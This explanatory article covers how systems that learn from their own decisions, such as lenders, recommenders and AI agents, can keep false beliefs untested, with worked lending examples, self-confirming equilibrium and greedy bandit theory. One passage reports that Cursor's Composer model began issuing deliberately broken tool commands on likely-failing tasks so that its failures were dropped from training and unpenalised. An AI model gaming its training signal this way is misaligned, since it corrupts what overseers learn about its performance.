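# Untested beliefs in AI systems that learn from their own decisions

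## How a system can fail to see its own mistakes

Many automated systems learn from the results of their own decisions. A bank's scoring model estimates how likely each applicant is to repay a loan, the bank lends to those with high scores, and their repayments become data for the next version of the model. Recommender systems, which choose the videos or articles a website shows, similarly learn from what people watch and click. In both cases the decisions determine which data exist. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, and a website gets no clicks on a video it never shows. If the bank's model is wrong about the rejected applicants, every later version can repeat the error.

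Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied this problem, mostly under different names. They often use "beliefs" to mean the estimates a system acts on, such as a repayment rate for some group of borrowers, without implying that the system has a mind.

### Acting, recording and retraining

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) breaks the cycle into steps. The lender fits a model to the loans it has on record. It then scores new applicants and approves everyone above a threshold. It adds the outcomes of the approved loans to the record and starts again. Computer scientists use the term "policy" for a rule that turns a case into an action. Here the policy is the model together with the threshold.

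A lender may need two years to learn whether a borrower repaid, but other systems learn from their decisions much faster. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company Cursor retrains its coding assistant, Composer. Engineers release a version, convert users' reactions into a reward signal, adjust the model's weights, test the result and release it, as often as every five hours. The cycle can also occur without retraining. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) deals with language-model agents whose weights stay fixed but which store notes on past tasks and use them in later ones, so their earlier behaviour still shapes the experience available to them.

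How much a decision reveals about the alternatives depends on the business. Someone who buys one stock each morning can look up in the evening how all the others did. A shop that sells a song for 5 learns a little about other prices, since the customer would also have bought it for 4. A news site that shows one headline learns nothing about the headlines it held back. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls the investor's situation full feedback and the news site's bandit feedback, after the gambler at a row of slot machines who sees a payout only from the machine just played. Slivkins uses "partial feedback" only for the shop's situation. Writers on lending and hiring use the term for any system that records only the result of the action it took, and this wider sense is more useful here. It also applies to AI agents. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*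 (2026) points out that the transcript of a session shows what the instructions in an agent's standing file did, but not what a missing instruction would have done.

In screening decisions, partial feedback is one-sided because an outcome is observed only for people who are accepted. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and used bail as its example, since a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem while consulting for a microlending company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. The company could easily evaluate cases where the officers had made a loan that the AI would have refused, because it had the repayment records. It had no such records for applicants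 the AI would have approved but the officers had refused, because those loans were never made.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two easily confused kinds of missing outcome. In the first, the outcome exists but stays hidden. Whether a skin lesion is cancerous doesn't depend on whether a doctor takes a sample, and a later test can settle it. In the second, the outcome never comes to exist, as with a loan that nobody made, which has no repayment history.

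### A lender and group B

Suppose a lender makes loans of 100. It earns a profit of 25 when a borrower repays and loses the full 100 when a borrower defaults. If a share p of borrowers repay, the average profit per loan is 25p − 100(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.8. The lender should therefore lend to any group in which more than 80% of borrowers repay.

Group B is new to this lender. In fact, 85% of its members would repay, and a loan to one of them would earn 6.25 on average, but the lender doesn't know this. It makes 20 loans to find out, and 14 borrowers repay, so it estimates the repayment rate at 70%. At that rate, each further loan would lose 12.50 on average, so the lender stops lending to group B. It then gets no new repayment data on the group, and next year's model, trained on the same 20 loans, gives the same 70% estimate.

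This result is unlucky but not remarkable. If borrowers repay or default independently of one another, a group with a true repayment rate of 85% produces 14 or fewer repayments out of 20 about 7% of the time. Fifteen repayments would also exclude the group, because the estimate would be 75%, still below the 80% cutoff. The lender therefore has about a 17% chance of wrongly dropping a group exactly like B. A lender that recalculated after every loan, and stopped lending as soon as the average fell below 80%, would make this mistake more often.

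This happens without any prejudice or bad arithmetic. If the lender had kept lending, 40 more loans at the true rate would have raised the running average back to 80%.

The error also runs in one direction, because the lender corrects its overestimates. Suppose group C repays only 75% of the time, but 17 of its first 20 borrowers repay. The lender estimates 85%, keeps lending, and lowers its estimate as more borrowers default. Psychologists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and, as *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* retells it, may never go near another one, hot or cold. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias can arise without complete avoidance. In Denrell's illustration, a learner draws two payoffs from a source with a true average of zero and a standard deviation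 of one. It then draws ten more if the first two averaged above zero, and only one more if they did not. Over many such learners, the final estimate averages about −0.14 and some 59% end up below the truth, because low first impressions get fewer new observations to correct them.

Whether people stay stuck this way seems to depend on the stakes. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, had volunteers choose repeatedly between two bags with identical contents, after an opening phase designed to make one bag look better. The volunteers showed a lasting bias when the best possible outcome of a draw was avoiding a loss, but not when they could win money.

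### Greedy choice, exploration and regret

The lender in the example is a greedy learner, meaning it always takes the action that its current estimates rank highest. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the simplest case of how this goes wrong. A learner tries several options once each, and each try pays either 0 or 1. If the best option happens to pay 0 and another pays 1, the learner never tries the best option again.

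Firms can still have good reasons to use greedy systems. An experiment can harm the person it is tried on, while mostly benefiting later customers. Slivkins and colleagues add that experiments take engineering work, which a firm must be willing to fund. Some systems also tend to be greedy without anyone designing them that way. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that language models choosing repeatedly between options turned small accidental differences into settled preferences that later evidence hardly changed.

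The alternative is exploration, which means taking an action partly for the information it yields. A lender explores if it approves, say, one in fifty of the group B applicants whom its model would reject. It expects to lose money on these loans. It makes them because the estimate behind that expectation might be wrong. (If it also records the one-in-fifty probability, known as the propensity, it can later use these few loans to judge rules it never tried.)

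To say what a policy costs, researchers measure regret, the reward lost against the best policy. Write m for the average reward of the best action, and m₁, m₂ and so on for the average rewards of the actions that the learner actually took. After t rounds

R(t) = t·m − (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ).

Regret can be high when accounting losses are low, and the reverse. On its first 20 loans to group B, the lender lost 250, since 14 repayments brought in 350 and six defaults cost 600. Its regret on those loans is zero, because lending was the right policy and the defaults were due to chance. The lender then makes no loans to the next 1,000 applicants from group B. It loses no money on them, but its regret is 6,250, which its books do not record.

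In the theory, how fast regret grows matters most. A stuck lender forgoes 6.25 on every applicant from group B, so its regret rises in a straight line, whereas the regret of a learner that eventually finds the best action rises more and more slowly. The lender did run a trial before it settled on a policy, but it fixed the trial at 20 loans, however many decisions lay ahead. Slivkins analyses a learner that tries every action N times and then sticks with the one that did best. N has to increase roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of decisions ahead to keep regret from growing in a straight line.

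### Whether the belief is false, whether choices block the data, and whether it lasts

A model that keeps rejecting group B may not be making a mistake. If group B really repaid 70% of the time, the lender would be right to refuse, and its records would look exactly as they do now. Chien and colleagues use the term "censoring" for a system's permanent failure to observe the outcomes of some group. They point out that censoring can be justified or unjustified, and that the system's own data isn't enough to tell which.

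The usual performance measures can also miss a system's mistakes when they are calculated from data the system collected itself. Chien and colleagues simulated two lenders, one that started with a representative sample of borrowers and one whose sample contained no repaying members of a group making up 15% of the population. The second lender's model rejected that whole group in every round. They scored both models by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks good borrowers above bad ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). On the data each lender had collected, the flawed model scored 0.811 and the sound one 0.795, so a manager with only that data would have preferred the flawed model. On an unbiased sample of the whole population, the flawed model scored 0.660 and the sound one 0.756.

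Most false beliefs are corrected by new data, so a false belief alone is also not enough to keep a system from seeing its mistakes. A weather service that underestimates rain gets a new reading the next day whatever it forecast. But when a lender refuses an applicant, the refusal itself stops the data. Something similar happened at Cursor, whose engineers at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Jackson and colleagues report that the model then began to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept the failures out of the training data and so avoided the penalty. That is a fault in a reward scheme more than a false estimate, but it shows how directly a system's behaviour can control what its next version learns from.

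Cursor's engineers found the problem and began counting broken commands as failures. A system can therefore delay its own correction without preventing it permanently. Denrell's learners are in a similar position, since they collect less data but still collect some, and their bias fades as observations accumulate. In lock-in, the system keeps a mistaken belief indefinitely because its own choices produce no data that would change it. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) proves how lock-in perpetuates itself in a theoretical model of two banks. A low-cost bank starts out overestimating how widely group B's returns vary. It makes no loan to the group in the first period, so it gets no data, keeps the same estimate, and makes no loan in any later period. A high-cost bank does lend to group B, but the low-cost bank never observes the repayments.

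### Three cases

In the original lending example, Group B repays 85% of the time whatever the lender believes. A modest number of loans would reveal this, but the lender never makes them. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the decision in such cases as a gate on the training data. It finds the same gate in hiring, where a firm learns only about the people it hired, and in policing, where a department registers crime only in the neighbourhoods it patrols. Economists call the lender's situation a self-confirming equilibrium if refusing is the best choice given its estimate and the estimate agrees with everything it can observe while refusing.

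More lending does not help when the model is too simple to represent the truth. Suppose two thirds of group B have steady wages and repay 95% of the time, and the other third work by the season and repay 65% of the time, so the average is still 85%. A model that allows only one rate per group will settle on 85%, and the lender will approve everyone and lose 18.75 on the average loan to a seasonal worker. The records include all those defaults, but they can't correct the model because it can't represent a second rate. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. Much of learning theory assumes this doesn't happen. Slivkins and colleagues, for instance, assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, a condition known as realizability. The lender's choices still affect what the model learns, since the single rate that fits best depends on which borrowers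 got loans.

A belief can also change the facts. Suppose the lender estimates that 70% of group B will repay, and charges the group more instead of refusing it loans. To break even at that repayment rate, it needs a profit of about 43 on each repaid loan, instead of the 25 it used to charge. If the heavier payments push enough borrowers into default, repayment does fall to 70%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) opens with an example of a high interest rate that causes the predicted default. It adds one from medicine, in which a forecast that a patient will probably die leads doctors to withdraw the treatment that might have prevented the death. In the lending case, the lender keeps receiving data, and the data match its model's estimate. But the idea that group B would have repaid at 70% on the ordinary terms is still false, and no loan on the new terms can test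 it.

Real lenders can face several of these problems at once. The simulated lender in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) observes outcomes only for the people it accepts, and its decisions change applicants' credit scores. A lender that refused most of group B and overcharged the rest would have no data on the people it refused and misleading data on those it overcharged.

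## Self-confirming equilibrium

The lender refuses group B because it expects only 70% of the group to repay. This decision is sensible given the estimate, but the estimate is false, and nothing in the lender's records contradicts it. Game theorists have a precise definition of this kind of state, which they developed as an alternative to the better-known Nash equilibrium for situations in which several people act on beliefs about one another.

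### Best responses and confirmed beliefs

A player's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the player believes everyone else will do. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's action is a best response to what the others actually do, so no player could gain by changing only their own action. For example, drivers who all keep to the right are in a Nash equilibrium. They learn what to expect from each other because they meet every day. It is much harder to explain how a player would learn how others would react to a move that nobody ever makes.

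Self-confirming equilibrium allows players to be wrong about what would follow moves they never make. The history of the idea in Fudenberg and Kamada's *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* (2015) starts with the economist Frank Hahn, who in 1977 described firms that misjudge demand at prices they never charge. In a 1987 undergraduate dissertation, Pierpaolo Battigalli defined a "conjectural equilibrium" for the case where everyone in the same role shares one belief and expects the other players to choose independently. Fudenberg and Levine arrived at the concept separately in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), gave it its present name and defined it without those two restrictions.

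Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, states the definition in its modern form. Write a for the player's action and s for everything the player doesn't control, including chance. The payoff is u(a, s). A feedback function f(a, s) gives the message the player receives afterwards. The player's conjecture μ is a probability distribution over s, and the true distribution is ν. An action a\* and a conjecture μ form a self-confirming equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

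- Best response: no other action has a higher expected payoff than a\* under μ.
- Confirmation: when the player takes a\*, the messages f(a\*, s) have the same distribution under μ as under ν.

With several players, both conditions must hold for every player at once, and each player's ν comes from what the others do in equilibrium. Nash equilibrium has the same best-response condition but requires μ = ν.

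The definition also works for a single agent facing chance. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022) applies it to decision makers who repeatedly face the same problem without knowing the true probabilities. The lender is one of these. Its actions are lending and refusing, and s is whether the applicant would repay. Lending pays 25 if the applicant repays and −100 if not, and refusing pays 0. The message is the repayment or default if the lender lends, and the same blank record if it refuses, whatever the applicant would have done.

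The lender's conjecture is 70%, but the true figure is 85%. At 70%, lending has an expected payoff of −12.50, so refusing is a best response. The conjecture is also confirmed, because the lender expects a blank record for every refused applicant and gets one. The lender is therefore in a self-confirming equilibrium.

Refusal would also be a self-confirming equilibrium if the lender put the repayment rate at 40% or 5%. A lender that refuses the whole group gets no repayment data to contradict its estimate, and refusal is a best response to any estimate up to 80%. Lending to the group is a self-confirming equilibrium too, but only with the correct estimate of 85%, because the repayment data would contradict any other. Lending to group C can't be a self-confirming equilibrium, because the data would confirm only the true rate of 75%, and at that rate the lender does better to stop.

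### When the outcome differs from Nash equilibrium

Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, since a correct conjecture always agrees with the feedback. According to Formenti, the reverse also holds if players can observe their own payoffs and what they learn about everything else does not depend on their own action. The investor who buys one stock each morning and looks up all the prices in the evening meets both conditions. The lender meets only the first, because it knows its own profits but learns about repayment only by lending.

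*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) lists four ways in which false beliefs can produce an outcome that occurs in no Nash equilibrium. Two players may disagree about how a third would act. A player may believe that several opponents' untested reactions are correlated when the opponents act independently. People in the same role may hold different beliefs, as when some branch managers of a bank lend to a group and learn its repayment rate while others refuse and never learn it. Players may also be wrong about the probabilities of chance events, which is the lender's mistake if repayment depends on borrowers' luck and circumstances.

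In a two-player game where the players know the odds of any chance events and everyone in the same role shares the same belief, every self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine don't find this very reassuring, because the matching Nash equilibrium may depend on a strange threat. One player avoids a move for fear of the other's reaction, and in the Nash equilibrium the other would react that way even if doing so left it worse off.

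In their more general Theorem 4, also from 1993, they claimed that players with "consistent" beliefs always reach a Nash outcome under some further conditions. Consistent beliefs are correct about everything that could happen if other players departed from their usual strategies. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved the theorem with a counterexample and proved a replacement that requires a stricter form of consistency. The original conclusion still holds for games in which players can always tell who departed from expected play.

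### Better feedback and knowledge of other people's motives

More informative feedback leaves fewer self-confirming equilibria. Formenti proves this by comparing two feedback functions, one of which reveals everything the other does and possibly more. A conjecture that correctly predicts the more detailed messages also predicts the cruder ones, so any equilibrium under the better feedback is also an equilibrium under the worse feedback. The reverse need not hold, because a conjecture can fit the crude messages and fail on the details.

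Suppose a credit bureau begins reporting that 85% of group B's town dwellers, who make up half the group, repay other lenders. If the lender has a single rule for the whole group, it can keep refusing only if it believes at most 75% of the villagers would repay. If the bureau's 85% figure covered nine tenths of the group, the lender would have to believe that at most 35% of the rest would repay. Above about 94% coverage, no belief about the rest could justify refusal.

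Players can also rule out some false beliefs by reasoning about their opponents' payoffs. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, consider a player who avoids a move because the opponent might respond harmfully. If the player knows the opponent's payoffs, and the harmful response would leave the opponent worse off than the alternative, the player should realise that the opponent wouldn't choose it. Dekel and colleagues call the states that survive this reasoning rationalizable self-confirming equilibria. They don't apply it to opponents who have already made an unexpected move, because those opponents' payoffs may differ from what everyone had supposed.

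Knowing what other people observe can also help. In an example from Fudenberg and Kamada, a player can stay out and get 0, or enter and receive whatever a second player wins or loses against a third at matching pennies, plus 0.1. (In matching pennies, each side picks heads or tails, and one wins if the picks match and the other wins if they differ.) If the other two play only when the first player enters, they get no practice while the first stays out, and the first may keep staying out for fear that the second would lose. But if they play every round and see each other's choices, they should settle into picking heads half the time, which makes entry worth 0.1 on average. The first player can work this out without ever watching them.

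This kind of reasoning helps a lender only to the extent that repayment is a choice. If borrowers mostly default because they lose their jobs, the lender can't infer from their preferences how often that happens.

### The Lucas critique and its opposite

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship measured under one government policy may break down when the policy changes. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with a peasant who can eat some seed corn, which is worth 1, or plant it and harvest 4. The ruler takes 1 of the harvest in peacetime and all 4 in wartime, and there is a war half the time. The peasant keeps 1.5 on average by planting, and so plants. An econometrician notices that the high tax brings in 4 and the low tax only 1, and advises the ruler to always charge the high tax. The peasant then eats the seed, and revenue falls to zero.

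Following the bad advice exposed the mistake, but a mistaken refusal to act produces no such evidence. Fudenberg and Levine call any false belief a superstition, and they argue that superstitions that prevent a good policy can last longer than those that lead to a bad one.

In their example, an international agency tells two countries to grant monopolies to a foreign investor. Each unit of investment is worth a combined 3 to the country and the investor under monopoly and 4 under competition, but the investor's own share is larger under monopoly. Occasionally one country refuses. The investor then moves everything to the other country, and the agency concludes that refusal means no investment. If both countries refused together, the investor would have nowhere better to go and would invest in both. The agency has data on refusals, but only by one country at a time, and these data are misleading.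 Small-scale experiments can therefore strengthen a false belief if the result depends on what everyone else is doing.

Fudenberg and Levine also simulated how well decision makers recover from each kind of mistake. The decision makers choose between a familiar option that pays 0 and a new one that pays +1 or −1 with an unknown average. The mistaken innovator thinks a bad new option is good, and the mistaken refuser thinks a good one is bad. The discount factor is the weight a decision maker gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's, so it is higher for more patient decision makers. The last two columns give the share of time spent on the better option, with later periods counting for less.

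| Believed average (wrong sign) | True average | Discount factor | Mistaken innovator | Mistaken refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.392 | 0.506 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.706 | 0.965 |

In the top row, for instance, the innovator expects +0.2 from a new option that averages −0.2, and the refuser expects −0.2 from one that averages +0.2. Innovators always learn the truth eventually, but they lose some payoff first. Refusers either never try the new option or try it and have a fair chance of learning the truth quickly. Patient refusers can do better than patient innovators, because the option they need to test is also the one they should be using. But a refuser who is pessimistic enough, such as one who expects an average of −0.5, never tries the new option, even if patient.

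### A superstition that patient people keep

*Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) argues that some false beliefs would survive even among people patient enough to experiment. Its example comes from the Code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian law code. Under the code's second law, a person accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If the accused drowned, the accuser got the house of the accused. If the accused survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused got the accuser's house. The law seems to rest on the assumption that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent.

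If people believed that lightning strikes criminals, the belief would deter crime as well as a system that needs witnesses and judges. *Superstition and Rational Learning* argues that this belief would not last, because patient young people would commit a few crimes to see what happened, find that lightning struck them no more often than anyone else, and keep committing crimes.

Under the river law, the young also commit a few crimes, but accusers truthfully name them and they go into the river. The river drowns people often enough that crime isn't worth the risk, so the young stop. The false belief about the innocent matters only to accusers, who could test it by accusing someone innocent. But the test could get the accuser killed, and because accusers can act only after a crime and crimes are rare, the result might be of no use for years. Even a patient and rational accuser therefore has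 little reason to try it.

Fudenberg and Levine describe the false belief about lightning as one step off the path of normal events, because a single unusual act is enough to test it. The belief about the river is two steps off, because testing it takes a crime and then a false accusation. They expect the second kind of belief to last longer, even if people occasionally do odd things for no reason. They acknowledge that the argument is complicated by the possibility that a criminal might also be the accuser and so get to act more often.

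The lender's belief about group B is like the one in the lightning story, because the lender could test it on any working day by making a loan. If the belief is wrong and persists, the cause must be impatience, strong pessimism or an unlucky trial. The lender also has beliefs about how group B's borrowers would behave after falling behind, such as how they would respond to a deferred payment. These are more like the beliefs in the river story, because they matter only after the lender has lent to the group and someone has missed a payment.

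### Fear of unknown odds

So far, the lender has kept refusing only because its estimate was false. It could also refuse with the right estimate if it disliked unknown odds strongly enough, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose the lender's best guess for group B is 85%, but it thinks the true rate could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. If it went by its best guess, it would expect to earn 6.25 per loan and approve. If it judged each action by its worst case, it would assume 75%, expect to lose 6.25 per loan, and refuse. It would then collect no data that could narrow the range.

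*Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) shows that this happens quite generally. In its example, a player can take a sure payment a little above 1 or enter one of two guessing games against an opponent who picks heads or tails. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one. The high-stakes game pays 4 or 0. Opponents pick heads half the time in both, so the games are worth 1.5 and 2 on average. Players who don't mind ambiguity all end up in the high-stakes game, because whatever they believe about the opponent, one of the two guesses seems worth at least 2.

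A moderately averse player who has spent a long time in the low-stakes game knows that it is worth 1.5. Because this player has never seen how opponents behave in the high-stakes game, they value it less and may keep playing the low-stakes one. An extremely averse player compares the worst cases, which are 1 and 0, takes the sure payment, and learns nothing about either game. The example assumes that players can't choose their guess by tossing a coin, which would guarantee an average of 2 in the high-stakes game whatever the opponent did.

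Battigalli and colleagues call the result a kind of "status quo bias". Experience removes uncertainty about an action that a player keeps taking, but not about the alternatives. They prove that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows as ambiguity aversion increases, if players observe their own payoffs.

The players in that theorem are unsure which of their models of the world is right, but they assume that one of them is. Formenti studies players who suspect that all their models may be wrong. (In Berk-Nash equilibrium, which a later section explains, the models can also all be wrong, but the players don't suspect it.) For each model q, such a player considers every other distribution p, adds a penalty c(p, q) that grows with the distance between them, and values an action at

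min over p of [U(a, p) + c(p, q)],

where U(a, p) is the action's expected payoff under p. A small penalty means strong doubt, because remote possibilities then count for more.

This doubt applies to familiar actions too, so it can undermine the status quo. In one of Formenti's examples, a risky action pays 1 if the opponent goes left and 0 otherwise, while a safe action always pays ½. The opponent goes left half the time, and the player knows this from full feedback. Both actions pay ½ on average, and in one Nash equilibrium players use both. With a penalty of (p − ½)², where p is the chance of left, the risky action is worth ¼ to a doubting player, while the safe action is still worth ½. Players with these doubts would not take the risky action, so this Nash equilibrium is not self-confirming.

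More doubt can also remove an equilibrium. If the opponent always goes left, a player with mild doubts values the risky action at ¾ and keeps taking it. If the player's doubts grow enough that the penalty falls below half its former size, the player values the risky action at less than ½ and switches to the safe one. Formenti recovers the pattern found by Battigalli and colleagues only by assuming that players observe their payoffs and consider only model errors that their feedback could not reveal.

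This doubt still favours refusing the loan, because refusing pays 0 under every model, while the payoff from lending depends on the model. Enough doubt could make a lender stop lending despite a long and accurate record of 85% repayment.

### How often it happens

An equilibrium concept identifies states that would last, but it doesn't tell us how often a learner ends up in one. Both lending and refusing are self-confirming equilibria for group B, and nothing in the definition makes either more likely. The 17% chance of wrongly dropping the group came from the size of the lender's trial. Formenti says that the thesis does not model the learning that leads to an equilibrium. *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2017) does model learning, and finds that a decision maker who dislikes uncertainty can experiment actively and still end up in a self-confirming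 state. This shows that learners can reach such states, but not how often they do.

Some proposed examples look doubtful once we consider how people would have learned. Fudenberg and Levine question Hahn's example, in which firms keep their prices fixed because they wrongly expect any change to reduce profits. In practice, firms and their rivals often make small price changes, and inflation alters real prices even when no firm changes its own, so a firm would probably discover its mistake. Fudenberg and Levine also discuss work on American inflation by Thomas Sargent, Noah Williams and Tao Zha, who found that a self-confirming equilibrium could not adequately explain either the rise of inflation in the 1970s or its fall in the 1980s. In such an equilibrium, a central bank could keep inflation high for years because it wrongly believed that lowering it would cause unemployment. A model in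 which the bank gradually corrected its mistake did better.

Laboratory experiments give some idea of what untested beliefs cost. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Responders who reject a low offer know what they are giving up. Proposers may also lose money by offering more than they need to, but they could find this out only by trying lower offers. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers unknowingly lost three to five times as much as responders knowingly gave up. In the centipede game, where two players take turns to stop or to let a shared pot grow, those who stopped too early lost seven times as much as players who deliberately gave money away at the end. However, subjects in such experiments usually play only about ten rounds, too few to tell whether they would have kept their untested beliefs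 for good.

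## When a learner that never experiments gets stuck

Whether a lender ends up refusing group B or lending to it depends on how the lender learns. Computer scientists have worked out when a greedy learner risks ending up in the wrong state and, in some cases, how large that risk is.

### One trial of each action

Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between two actions, a better one that succeeds 70% of the time and a worse one that succeeds 50% of the time. It tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher success rate so far. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the better action fails its trial and the worse one succeeds. The better action then has an observed success rate of zero. The worse action's rate will drift down towards 50%, but it can't reach zero because the action has already succeeded once. The learner therefore never tries the better action again.

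The learner can also get stuck if both trials fail, which again has probability 0.15. If it breaks ties at random, it switches between the two actions until one succeeds, and then never tries the other again. The worse action is the first to succeed 5 times out of 12, which raises the chance of getting stuck to about 21%. Some learners whose trials both succeed will get stuck later, so the total chance is higher.

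A stuck learner loses 0.2 per round on average. Even if we count only the 15% from the simplest case, expected regret grows by at least 0.03 per round for as long as the learner runs.

### Decoys

In this example, the results of one action give no information about the other. Learners often have background knowledge that links the actions. If the learner knew that the two success rates add up to 1.2, it could infer from the worse action's 50% rate that the other action succeeds 70% of the time, and it would switch. Slivkins and colleagues prove a theorem that covers any such background knowledge, provided the learner has a finite list of hypotheses and one of them is true.

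Write f(a) for the average reward of action a under hypothesis f. Let f\* be the true hypothesis and a\* the best action. After each round, the greedy learner finds the hypothesis that fits its data best, in the sense of least squared error, and takes the action that this hypothesis ranks highest. A decoy is a hypothesis f_dec on the learner's list, with best action a_dec, such that

f_dec(a_dec) = f\*(a_dec) < f\*(a\*).

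The equality means the decoy is right about the action it recommends, so taking that action never refutes it. The inequality means some other action is better.

Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if the true average reward of any inferior action is enough to show that the action is inferior. In other words, every hypothesis that is right about this action's reward must rank some other action above it. A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy, because a hypothesis that breaks this rule is a decoy. The theorem then has two parts:

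- If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy learner's expected regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, whatever data it started with.
- If the problem has a decoy and the learner starts with one trial of each action, there is a positive probability p that it takes the decoy's action in every later round. Its expected regret then grows by at least p × (f\*(a\*) − f\*(a_dec)) per round.

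Greedy learners succeed when there is no decoy because they eventually stop taking any inferior action. If a learner keeps taking one, the average reward it observes settles near the action's true value. The list of hypotheses is finite, so there is a smallest gap between this true value and any other value the hypotheses give for the action. Once the learner has estimated the average more precisely than that gap, only hypotheses that are right about the action still fit. With no decoy, all of them rank another action higher, so the learner switches.

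The proof that a decoy can trap the learner combines two chance events. In the initial trials, every action except the decoy's own happens to give a result close to what the decoy predicts. After that, the average reward of the decoy's own action stays close to its true value in every round. If both happen, the decoy always fits best, and the learner never collects the data that would count against it. Each event has a positive probability, and the two are independent because they involve different actions, so the probability of both is positive.

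This result gives little reason to favor greedy learning, because Slivkins and colleagues show that almost any method would succeed in a self-identifiable problem, as long as it stops taking actions that its data have shown to be inferior.

They also find that decoys are very common. Suppose a shop knows that its revenue follows a curve with one peak, and how sharply the curve bends, but not where the peak is. If the shop charges slightly less than the best price, there is a second curve with the same bend whose peak is exactly at the shop's price and revenue. A shop that believed in this second curve would see the revenue it expected and have no reason to change its price. Hahn's firms, which misjudge demand at prices they never charge, are in much the same position.

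### The lender's decoy

A decoy is a self-confirming belief, held by a single agent, that makes an inferior action look best. The theorem shows that a greedy learner has some chance of getting stuck with a decoy.

The version above assumes that rewards vary around their averages in a bell curve, whereas a loan either earns 25 or loses 100. Slivkins and colleagues prove another version that covers such cases. In that version, the learner picks the hypothesis that makes its data most likely, and a decoy must correctly predict the whole distribution of what the learner observes, not just the average reward. The proof requires more than one initial trial of each action, and any outcome that is possible under one hypothesis must be possible under all of them.

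Suppose the lender's hypotheses for group B are all the whole percentages from 1% to 99% except 80%, where lending and refusing would tie. Every hypothesis below 80%, including the lender's 70%, is then a decoy, because refusing would be the better action if it were true, and it correctly predicts the result of refusing. Group C has no decoy, because lending is the only inferior action for that group, and lending reveals the group's true rate.

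### How large the risk is

The theorem guarantees that p is positive, but p may be extremely small. The proven minimum has the form e^(−cK/Γ²), where K is the number of actions and c is an unspecified constant. Γ is the smallest nonzero difference between the decoy's prediction for an action and any other hypothesis's prediction for the same action. With two actions, Γ = 0.1 and c = 1, the minimum is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Slivkins and colleagues warn that the failure probability "could be quite low".

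A low minimum doesn't mean the real risk is low. The risk is at least 21% in the two-action example, and 17% for the lender's trial of 20 loans. But showing that a system is likely to get stuck requires a calculation for the particular case, not just finding a decoy.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gives better estimates for two actions that reveal nothing about each other. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, read all the earlier reviews of two products, and buy the one that looks better. No customer wants to experiment for the benefit of the others, so together they behave like a greedy learner.

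Suppose each product starts with N reviews. The better product can lose if all N of its reviews are bad. If 70% of customers like it, this has probability 0.3 to the power N, or about six in a million for N = 10. But it can also lose if its early reviews are only somewhat disappointing and the other product's average never falls below its own. Counting both cases, Banihashem and colleagues show that the risk is at least on the order of 1/√N, as long as the difference in quality is no more than about 1/√N. A hundred times as many reviews would then cut this minimum only tenfold. When the difference is larger, the minimum falls much faster, because N reviews are enough to tell which product is better.

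Similarly, small trials often mislead the lender because Group B's repayment rate is only five points above the cutoff. Increasing the trial from 20 loans to 100 would reduce the chance of wrongly dropping the group at the end of the trial from 17% to about 7%, and increasing it to 400 would reduce that chance to about 0.3%.

Mild optimism reduces the risk but does not remove it. Banihashem and colleagues model customers who may value a product anywhere within √(η/n) of its average rating, where n is its number of reviews and η measures how far customers may stray from the data. For any fixed η, the probability of failure stays above some positive level, however many customers follow. This level falls exponentially as η increases. To remove the risk, η must grow with the logarithm of the number of customers, as it does in some standard exploration algorithms.

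Pessimism gives no such protection. Customers who mark products down for uncertainty penalize the one with the fewest reviews most, and that is usually the neglected one. Their proven minimum risk is the same as that of customers who follow the averages. But a few optimists can help a lot, because they keep reviewing the neglected product and everyone else can read their reviews.

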